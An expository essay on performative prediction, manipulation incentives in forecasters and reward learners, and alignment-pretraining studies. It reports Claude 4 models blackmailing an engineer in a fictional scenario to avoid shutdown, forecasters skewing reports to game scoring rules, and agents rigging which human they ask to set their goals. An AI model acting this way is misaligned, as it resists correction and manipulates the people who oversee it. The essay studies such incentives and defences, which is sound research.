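*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a lender predicts that a borrower is likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely.

Let f(p) be the true chance of an event once a forecaster has announced the chance p. The announcement is accurate if f(p) = p, and p is then a fixed point, a prediction that is still right after people have reacted to it. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give a bank run as an example:

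f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper announces a 50% chance of a run, the true chance becomes 47.6%. If it announces 70%, the true chance becomes 71.8%. Only announcements of 10%, 60% and 90% are accurate. The same bank with the same depositors can therefore be fairly safe or close to collapse, depending on which accurate forecast the newspaper announces.

If f has no sudden jumps, it has at least one fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a case with none. The authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, which is otherwise certain. No forecast can be right, because the true chance is zero after a forecast above 50% and 100% after any other.

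### Why an inaccurate forecast can score better

People usually reward forecasters with a proper scoring rule, under which an honest report gets the best expected score as long as the report doesn't influence the outcome. Under squared error, one such rule, a forecaster who announces probability p loses (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70% whatever she says, her expected loss is 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

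Now suppose that her report matters, and that

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

The only accurate report is 0.5. Her expected loss has two parts, one for being wrong about the chance and one for the event being hard to predict:

(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

If she reports 0.5, she loses nothing on the first part and 0.25 on the second. If she reports 0, the true chance falls to 10%, and she loses 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If she reports 1, the true chance rises to 90%, and she again loses 0.10. Her total loss for a report of p simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5, the only accurate report. A forecaster that minimizes this loss and accounts for its own influence will therefore report 0 or 1, moving the true chance to 10% or 90%.

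The result is worse in the bank run example. A prediction of either 10% or 90% would be accurate and receive an expected penalty of 0.09. Predicting that a run is certain makes it 94.6% likely and receives an expected penalty of 0.054, the lowest of any prediction.

Weaker influence produces milder errors. Under squared error, unless the best report is 0 or 1, it satisfies

p − f(p) = slope × (p − ½),

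where the slope is how much the true chance moves when the report moves slightly. If f(p) = 0.49 + 0.3p, for example, the accurate report is 70%, but the best-scoring report is 85%, after which the true chance is 74.5%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for typical smooth response functions and any smooth proper scoring rule, the best report short of certainty is almost never a fixed point. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of cases it was more than 0.138.

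These results concern a forecaster that chooses its report for the effect on its score. Developers normally train predictors on past data, which the predictions can't change. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways a system might still come to choose its reports like this. It might search through possible reports for the one with the best expected score. Developers or customers might keep the systems with the best records, some of which did well by influencing events. A system trained only on history might also start to use its influence once it knows that people act on its answers. These are possibilities, and Hudson's experiments produce the behaviour by building the influence directly into the training.

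### Changing the scoring rule

With two possible outcomes, a designer can choose a scoring rule that keeps the best report as close to accurate as they like, provided there is a known limit on how steeply f can rise or fall. Oesterheld and colleagues do this by penalizing errors exponentially more heavily as the reported chance goes up. For f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, if the rule penalizes a small error about 14 times as heavily near two thirds as near one half, the best report is 75%, and the true chance is then 70%. To get a report of 55%, with a true chance of 54%, the ratio has to be about 600,000. They prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has such uneven penalties. A person paid under such a rule would earn millions for care at some probabilities and pennies at others, and a program trained this way might predict badly wherever the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes,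 no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy.

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability. If the same announcement applies to two separate events with the same chance, one can multiply the forecaster's two errors,

(p − y₁)(p − y₂),

where each y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the events are independent, the expected value is (p − f(p))², which is the first part of the loss without the second. The forecaster then does best by reporting 0.5 in the example above. The cost is that one needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast, and a bank can't fail twice to provide a second data point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits.

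### Stable predictions and best predictions

The system could also ignore its influence, report the current chance of the event, and update after observing how people react. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that arise when people use it, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is evaluated on the data that arise from its own use.

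"Performative Prediction" illustrates the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a biased coin. In one version of the example, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + *t*, and the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2*t*. The stable model has *t* = 0.25. It predicts 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model has *t* = ⅓. It predicts 83% when the true figure is 77%, but its squared error is slightly lower because the coin has become more predictable. "Optimal" here means best for the forecaster's score, so a reader who wants to know the chance of heads is better off with the stable model.

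Retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people don't react too strongly. Otherwise it may never settle. Suppose drivers avoid a road when a jam seems likely, so that a forecast of p makes the true chance of a jam f(p) = 1 − p. A forecast of 30% then produces a true chance of 70%. If each new forecast matches the last true chance, the forecasts alternate between 30% and 70% forever, although a forecast of 50% would be accurate.

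When f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p, retraining converges to 50%. A forecaster who starts at 90% moves to 82%, then 75.6%, and so on. The 50% report has the highest possible loss, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that methods for finding stable points can lead to such a result. The warning matters if the user wants a low loss, as when a shop predicts demand to stock its shelves. It matters less for a forecaster whose job is to tell people the truth.

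A more serious problem arises when there are several fixed points. In the bank run, a forecaster who starts at 59% and keeps updating ends at 10%, while one who starts at 61% ends at 90%. Both end up accurate and neither is trying to influence the outcome, but whether the bank survives may depend on a rounding error in the first estimate.

### Who chooses among several fixed points?

A forecaster that accounts for its influence will also favor some predictions over others. Oesterheld and colleagues show that even if the scoring rule forces it to be accurate, it prefers the highest or the lowest fixed point. With the exponential rule above, it would predict a 90% chance of a bank run. A mirror image of the rule, with the highest stakes at low probabilities, would make it predict 10%. The designer of the scoring rule may therefore decide, perhaps unknowingly, whether the bank fails.

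*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that treats its published predictions as interventions. When several predictions would each make themselves true, the system chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. For the bank, the criterion could be to choose the lowest probability of a run that would still prove accurate. But many forecasts help some people and harm others, so somebody has to make a political decision about which outcome to prefer before the system can answer a factual question.

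*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that any rule for picking one answer leaves discretion that a capable system could use to bring about outcomes it favours. It proposes reporting a set of answers instead, which removes the choice. But a depositor who reads that the chance of a bank run is between 10% and 90% learns little about whether to withdraw her money.

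### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that has nothing to gain from influencing its readers. On a small random share of occasions, called erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic process waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. On all other occasions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. Because only unread answers can be rewarded, the oracle does best by predicting what would happen if nobody read its answer.

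They tested the idea by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the prediction, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people did read it, a company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what the companies would make if nobody read its predictions, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have made 6, it predicted 6, and the company then made 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been accurate, because the company would then have made 10.5, but the network wasn't trained to find it.

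This kind of error is welcome in a warning. In the Covid case, the oracle would predict a large outbreak, the authorities would act, and the outbreak would not happen. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because someone acted on them. But someone deciding whether to leave money in the bank needs a forecast that accounts for how everyone else will react to it.

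The method also has practical drawbacks. If one answer in 100 is erased, the oracle learns from only 1% of its answers, and people go without the information in the erased ones. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. To ask whether a treatment works, they have to be willing to test it even if the answer is erased. The automatic scoring process must also be safe from tampering. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a design that avoids some of the waste by making erasures happen only in the model the system uses for planning, so the system's safety depends on that model.

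### Making forecasters compete

A forecaster can also say what will happen under each possible response. The forecast "There will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it" is true whatever the authorities do. Boeken and colleagues show that if a forecast affects the outcome only through the response, exactly one set of conditional forecasts is correct.

The forecaster may still have a reason to lie, because people can check only the forecast for the response they choose. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm. Plan A succeeds half the time and plan B a quarter of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses A, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, she chooses B, the worse plan, and never tests the claim about A. The forecaster's expected error is then only 0.1875, because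 B usually fails and its outcome is therefore easier to predict.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by how much it outperforms the others. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success, and one forecaster says so while the other falsely says 20%. The decision maker judges each plan by its more favourable forecast and chooses A. The liar's expected error is 0.34 and the honest forecaster's is 0.25, so the liar loses by 0.09. If both had said 20%, either could have gained 0.09 by telling the truth. Making the outcome more predictable no longer helps a forecaster, because it improves both scores equally. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the decision maker takes the action she would prefer if she knew the truth, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this. This kind of honesty is therefore unlikely to arise unless someone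 designs for it.

In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, models trained without competition became more accurate about the actions they steered the decision maker towards but less accurate overall. Competing models kept improving on both measures, and the decision maker did better. Competition also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, faster than training without the incentive to manipulate did.

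The proof assumes that all the forecasters have the same information and guarantees strict honesty only about the action taken. The list of actions also has to be detailed. In Hudson's example, a professor asks which restaurant to visit without listing the dishes. A forecaster could predict that she won't enjoy her lunch, leading her to order something cheap and not enjoy it. Searching a longer list needn't take long, since ten rounds of halving are enough for 1,000 actions. Hudson also assumes the decision maker's preferences are fixed, although forecasts might change those too.

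Copies of the same model create a further problem. The proof assumes that a forecaster treats its rival's forecast as fixed when choosing its own, as a causal decision theorist would. But two copies that always give the same forecast will tie whatever they say, so a copy that treats its own report as evidence of the other's expects a score of zero whether it lies or not. Hudson's simulation avoids this because the training holds the rival's forecast fixed.

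### When a model predicts itself

A language model that acts by sampling from its own predictions is an extreme case. If it is playing an AI assistant and predicts a 30% chance that the assistant will lie in some situation, it will lie 30% of the time. That means f(p) = p, so every prediction is accurate. The expectation produces the behaviour, unlike in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent's strange belief didn't change the value of the $10 bill. Checking predictions for accuracy can't correct a bad expectation, so the source of the expectation may matter a great deal.

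Much of it comes from text about AI, including novels about murderous computers and research papers about deceptive models. In 2025 Alex Turner suggested that such text might lead models to act against their developers' intentions, and called this self-fulfilling misalignment.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first large controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, on about 550 billion tokens each. One version saw ordinary web text, and another saw web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two saw the ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents, such as news stories and film plots, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves badly (for one version) or well (for the other). They then asked all four versions what an AI assistant would do in 4,174 situations, each with one good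 and one bad option. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions below, but none were written for the second set.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect that carried over to new situations, while the bad examples had a small effect that did not. After Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, the model that had seen extra bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Bad examples left a lasting effect in some versions where the model saw them only late in training. The benefit of good examples lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and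 harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

These results are stronger evidence that text about good AIs helps than that text about bad AIs harms. They also give little reason to stop people writing about the dangers of AI, because adding good examples worked much better than removing the existing discussion. Each covered question had about 2,800 documents, so part of the effect on those questions may come from the model having learned the answers. The models were also too weak to carry out tasks, and Tice and colleagues trained each version only once.

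OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tests the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of good examples, one on 340 million tokens of bad examples and one on neither. All three then learned to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and tended to fade during the later training. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the untreated copy. On one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the bad examples helped more than the good ones. When the models worked as agents, they did not differ significantly on average.

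A self-fulfilling expectation can't explain why stories about bad AIs would improve behaviour. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document make the subject of misbehaviour more salient, which may help the model learn good conduct later. The documents might also make the model better at noticing when it is being tested.

Anthropic's results are more favourable to the hypothesis. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the models' safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model acted as an agent in a dramatic situation, it treated the prompt as the start of a story and did what AIs in such stories do. In a related test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other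 than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how the model should behave) and on stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

A simpler explanation for the name effect is that the safety training may have attached good behaviour to the name "Claude" without making the model expect anything bad of other AIs. The documents may also have taught the model what to value, in addition to what to expect of itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good behaviour in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also gave ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which the model advised *users* on their dilemmas worked as well as training on a much larger set of examples resembling the test. Those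 conversations don't describe how AIs behave, so changing the model's expectations about AIs can't be the only way to reduce misconduct.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used an invented world so that text a model might already have read wouldn't affect the results. In this world, the model assigns ships to trade routes and can either follow a charter or maximise profit. The researchers trained a large open model, GLM-4.5-Air, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the examples (2%) showed a dispatcher choosing profit over the charter. When they reversed the roles, a model trained on text about profit-seekers went from choosing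 profit 92% of the time to 46%.

If this holds for text about AI in general, a modest amount of later training could override the influence of both gloomy and hopeful stories. Baines and colleagues also found that documents describing a rule taught the model less than documents that included examples of someone following it. This suggests that some of the effect in all these experiments comes from imitating examples, which would not require the model to have a view of itself. The models trained with and without the 2% of profit-seeking examples also talked about the charter in much the same way and claimed about equally often to prefer rules to profit, so their statements about themselves did not reveal that one of them had changed.

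## Can evidence from actions be used to manipulate?

If an agent chooses actions for what they indicate about the world, someone who understands its reasoning can get it to pay for good news by controlling which true facts reach it and when. A published forecast can change an event by changing how people act, but this manipulator can profit from news that has no effect on the event.

### A truthful letter

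XOR blackmail is the problem that Mythos 5 encountered as a story about a scandal. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. A predictor that never lies finds out whether the rumour is true and whether she would pay $1,000 after reading a certain letter. It sends the letter only if the house has termites or she will pay, but not both. The letter explains this rule and asks for the money.

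Suppose the predictor is never wrong and she is reading the letter. If she pays, the house must be sound, and she loses $1,000. If she refuses, it must have termites, and she loses $1,000,000. Under EDT she therefore pays. Under CDT she refuses, because the termites are either there or not and paying won't change that.

If the ordinary chance of termites is 1%, 10,000 such homeowners fare as follows:

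| | 100 houses with termites | 9,900 sound houses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | No letter; lose $1,000,000 | Letter; lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Owners who would refuse | Letter; lose $1,000,000 | No letter; lose nothing | $10,000 |

There are 100 infested houses in both rows. As Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a willingness to pay only changes when the letter comes. The causal graph explains why paying still looks like good news:

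termites → letter ← disposition to pay

The termites and the disposition are independent, but they have a common effect, and she knows it has occurred. This links them, just as Muggsy's shortness linked his two genes.

The letter is true, and she is right that payers who receive it have sound houses, so checking the facts wouldn't protect her. The predictor exploits how she gets from her beliefs to a choice, without deceiving her. She would still pay if it asked for $999,000, and owners like her would then lose $999,010 on average.

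The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. Suppose it correctly predicts 60% of payers and 60% of refusers, whether or not they have termites. Once she gets the letter, the chance of termites is 0.67% if she pays and 1.49% if she refuses. That difference is worth about $8,200 to her, so she pays the $1,000. She would pay at any accuracy above about 51.3%.

### What an evidentialist can reply

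The tickle defence doesn't help, since the homeowner may know her beliefs and desires perfectly and still pay. She can avoid paying if she is already certain that she will refuse, because EDT can't evaluate an action with a probability of zero. But Yudkowsky and Soares cite Joyce's objection that a theory of choice should not need somebody to convince the agent of the right answer first.

Yudkowsky and Soares also say that ratification fails, because an owner who knows she will pay still regards refusing as terrible news. They are right if she keeps judging acts by their news. But if she judges them by their effects, refusing is the only ratifiable act. Once she is sure she will pay, she should be sure that the house is sound, and then keeping her $1,000 looks better. An evidentialist can adopt this test, but it gets the right answer by comparing acts the way a causalist does.

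She could instead repeat the taunt about wealth, since among people holding a letter, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000. But this comparison leaves out owners who got no letter, and whether an owner gets one depends partly on her willingness to pay. Among all owners, refusers are richer by $990 on average. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers are richer even when we count everyone, so an evidentialist can consistently treat that result as support for her view while admitting that this one counts against it.

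The best reply is to choose a policy before any letter arrives. At that point the chance of termites is 1% whether the policy is to pay or to refuse, and paying costs $990 more on average. An ordinary evidentialist who foresaw the scheme would spend up to $990 on a device that stopped her from paying, if she could install it before the predictor examined her. An updateless evidentialist doesn't need the device, but she does need resolve. If the letter comes, she will know that she has termites, and she must still refuse even though paying would be evidence that she doesn't.

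Some evidentialists hope to avoid the problem by allowing that the reader might be a simulation. Suppose the predictor always simulates her reading the letter before it decides whether to send one. If she follows SIA, her chance of termites is about 0.5% if she pays and 2% if she refuses, so she still pays. If she is a halfer, who doesn't favour possibilities in which she reads the letter more often, the chance is 1% either way, so she refuses. Whether the reply works therefore depends on how she counts her copies, as in the Sleeping Beauty case.

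### Threats in which something does depend on the agent

An agent should not always ignore what its acts indicate when someone demands money. Suppose the predictor writes to everyone, and has put termites in the houses of those it expected to refuse. When the letter arrives, it is again too late to affect the termites, so an owner who follows CDT refuses. But in this case the termites are there because she was disposed to refuse. People who would pay lose $1,000 each, while people who would refuse lose $1,000,000.

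Other threats work on causal agents. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) first described XOR blackmail, with a stock-trading program as the victim and a blackmailer who has its source code. The paper also describes a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost the program at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day. The blackmailer would lose money too, so releases the virus only when quite sure the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying does prevent the damage, so the program pays under both CDT and EDT. A program that predictably refused would never have faced the threat.

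| Threat | What the act of paying causes | What a policy of paying causes | EDT | CDT | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter about existing termites | Loss of $1,000 | Letters go to sound houses | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Predictor infests refusers' houses | Loss of $1,000 | No termites | pay | refuse | pay |
| Virus already released | Virus stops | Blackmailer releases the virus | pay | pay | refuse |

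Neither theory recommends the best policy in all three cases. An updateless agent does better because it considers what its policy would change. But it has to know how the other party chooses its victims. For example, if the predictor in the second row threatened only people it expected to pay and left everyone else's house alone, refusing would become the better policy.

### Selling silence and selling noise

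A manipulator can also charge an evidentialist for withholding information from her. Isaacs and Levinstein discuss a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. She knows that if she sees the contents, she will take both boxes whatever they are. With a 99% accurate predictor, she expects $11,000 if they show her and $990,000 if they don't. Under EDT, she would therefore pay up to $979,000 not to see the contents. A causalist would pay nothing, since she takes both boxes in either case, but a seller can take her money with the adversarial offer.

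These examples make Lewis's charge of "managing the news" more precise. In a reply reported by Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed points out that a real ostrich would tamper with its own beliefs, for example by taking a pill that made everything seem fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it isn't evidence that things are going well. For the same reason, an evidentialist doesn't avoid reading her bank statement. She manages the news only when her act is evidence of something she can't affect.

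Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate the point with a company that warns people of a migraine the day before it comes. For an extra fee, the company will add some false warnings, so that each warning is less alarming. Under EDT nobody buys the false warnings, since they don't change the number of migraines. But someone who has just received a warning would be pleased to learn she had bought them. If paying now were evidence that she had paid earlier, she would pay under EDT, for the same reason that John paid for extra red lights.

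In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper (2020) argues that even a system much more capable than people could have weaknesses of this kind. A flaw that causes bad choices only in rare, contrived situations need not reduce a system's ordinary performance, so it may persist. Casper tests a decision procedure by asking whether an agent that wants as much utility as possible would commit to it in advance. EDT, CDT and any agent that revises its plans after each observation all fail this test in some cases. Casper suggests that people might use some of these flaws to contain a dangerous system, while others would only cause harm.

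The argument relies on thought experiments, and the behaviour of trained models only partly supports it. Mythos 5 refused to pay the blackmailer, although it had recognised the problem. The models that cooperated with strangers because their coin tosses matched showed a cruder weakness.

### Choosing whom to ask

The homeowner can't affect the termites, so her good news is empty. But an agent that learns its goals from people can often change what it learns. Designers use this kind of learning when they can't write down a satisfactory reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts while it is still learning, its actions can affect people's answers.

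Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 if the child's goal becomes banking, but only 1 if it becomes medicine, because that goal is harder to achieve. The child wants to do as well as possible by whichever goal it ends up with.

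Suppose the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". It will ask its mother and collect 10. It learns nothing by asking, since it chose its goal when it chose whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes the goal it ends up with, averaged over the possible answers.

Now suppose that the parents always agree, and are equally likely to favour either career. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer reveals a fact that was already settled. This process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends only on what the world is like:

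P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history).

The sum is over possible worlds. The agent's actions can give it evidence about which world it is in, but they can't change the goal that goes with each world, so the agent has no incentive to steer the answers.

A process can also be influenceable but impossible to rig. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. The child then has a 50% chance of a banking goal whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the process. But in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's goal depends on which parent it asks. No single value of P(goal | world) fits that world, so the process is influenceable.

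An agent can exploit even this weaker kind of influence. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half in either case, so the process is unriggable. But the program does better by swapping, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

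They prove that every unriggable process produces the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one, provided the designer allows for enough possible worlds, but the goals in the equivalent process can be strange. In the example of the two independent parents, if both would say "banker", the equivalent goal is one and a half times success in banking minus half of success in medicine. The equivalence therefore offers little reassurance if the parents meant something simpler.

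### What such agents do

A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every goal it might adopt. Suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother, whatever its goal. It still asks her, because it would then get 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 point after asking the father. Yet asking her is the worse choice whether its goal is banking or medicine. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process would lead to sure losses like this after some relabelling of its possible goals, and that no unriggable process does.

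They also trained simple agents in a small grid, with money on one square and a stethoscope on another. Each step cost 0.1. The agent could visit either parent before going for one of the objects, and if it asked neither, it gave each goal a weight of one half. They took the mother's answer as the correct goal and scored the agents by it:

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent learned to do | Its score | Best score |
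|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walk to the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely answers | Ask the father, who was nearer, and obey him | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the agent already knew what the mother would say, but its goal wouldn't change until it heard her. In the second, it knew that either parent would say "doctor", and avoided asking so that half of its goal would still be banking. It scored 4.9 by its own reckoning. Avoiding the question looks like an ostrich's behaviour, but the agent's reason differs from the homeowner's, because her payment was only evidence about the termites, whereas asking a parent *causes* the agent's goal to change.

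The best-scoring agents used a counterfactual goal, which was whatever the mother would have said if the agent had followed a fixed default policy of going straight to her. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent that has to maximise the reward somebody will write down and put in an envelope in an hour can write the note itself. Forging the note gains the agent nothing if it instead has to maximise the reward that person *would* have written had nobody switched the agent on, because the forgery is no evidence of what they would have written. The counterfactual oracle, which gets a reward only for answers that nobody reads, relies on the same idea.

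The method can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the designers must first choose a default policy, which in the grid meant choosing the mother over the father. The agent must also be able to work out what would have happened under that policy. People also lose some of their power to correct the agent, because a learning process that they can modify while it runs is, according to Armstrong and colleagues, almost certainly riggable. Designers who want to keep that power will have to accept that the agent has some incentive to manipulate them.

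The condition also deals only with causal influence. It treats the agent's actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the world except through their results. Suppose an assistant was trained partly on a user's writing, so its leanings are evidence of hers. If choosing a banking plan would raise the probability that she wants one from 50% to 60%, an evidential assistant would count this in favour of the plan, even though it can't influence what she wants. If it can observe its leaning directly, it should use that as evidence about her and then ignore what the choice adds, as the smoker does with her craving. If it can't, it can still favour a plan because choosing it would be evidence that she wants it, even when the learning process is uninfluenceable.

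### Ignoring some of an act's effects

A designer can also let an agent affect people while removing its reason to do so deliberately. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what condition it should be in and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. Few people would want to write a reward function for a person's political beliefs, for example, but a system that recommends articles could earn more clicks by making those beliefs more predictable.

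In a causal graph, the recommender's choice affects its reward along two kinds of path:

choice → clicks

choice → user's preferences → clicks

A path-specific objective counts only the first. It scores each act by the reward that would follow if the delicate state developed as it would have after some default act:

score(act) = reward(act, delicate state under the default act).

The recommender can still learn what users like and respond when their tastes change. It just gets no credit for changing them.

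Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so it takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way.

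As that last detail shows, the agent no longer has a reason to push people into the river, but it has no reason to pull them out either. A recommender with this objective would likewise have no incentive to correct a user's false belief, even when it easily could, if its designers had classed users' beliefs as delicate. The agent also earns less reward by design, 1 instead of 10 in this case, which a company that measures its systems by total reward would see as a fault.

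The default is also difficult to specify. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what would have happened under a trustworthy policy, using a rule of thumb for how the state normally develops, or freezing the state as it is now. Freezing is the easiest, but it assumes that people would hardly have changed on their own. Over more than one step, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, because nobody can observe a user's clicks under one series of recommendations together with the preferences she would have had under another. The designers also need a causal graph and some way of observing the delicate state, and they must decide what counts as delicate, which is an ethical question.

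Counterfactual goals like those of Armstrong and colleagues are a special case of this design, in which the delicate state is whatever determines the agent's reward. An older proposal, to learn a model of a user's preferences once and then freeze it, is another special case. All of these approaches still allow side effects, so they are safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that an agent that isn't trying to change it is unlikely to damage it.

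Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks recommended articles, and copies of the most successful networks periodically replaced the least successful. Users clicked more often on topics they liked, and grew fonder of whatever topics they saw. Scoring the networks with a path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. An earlier method kept moving the networks between groups of users so that no network would benefit from changes it had caused. This slowed the drift at first but led to more drift by the end.

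Preferences still drifted, though, even when the recommendations were completely random, because in this simulation any exposure to a topic made people like it more. Accurate recommendations moved preferences faster, since an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues give a worse example, in which the articles that most interest a user would also radicalise him. A recommender that isn't rewarded for changing his views will still choose those articles because they interest him, and he will end up just as radical as if its objective had been to change his views.
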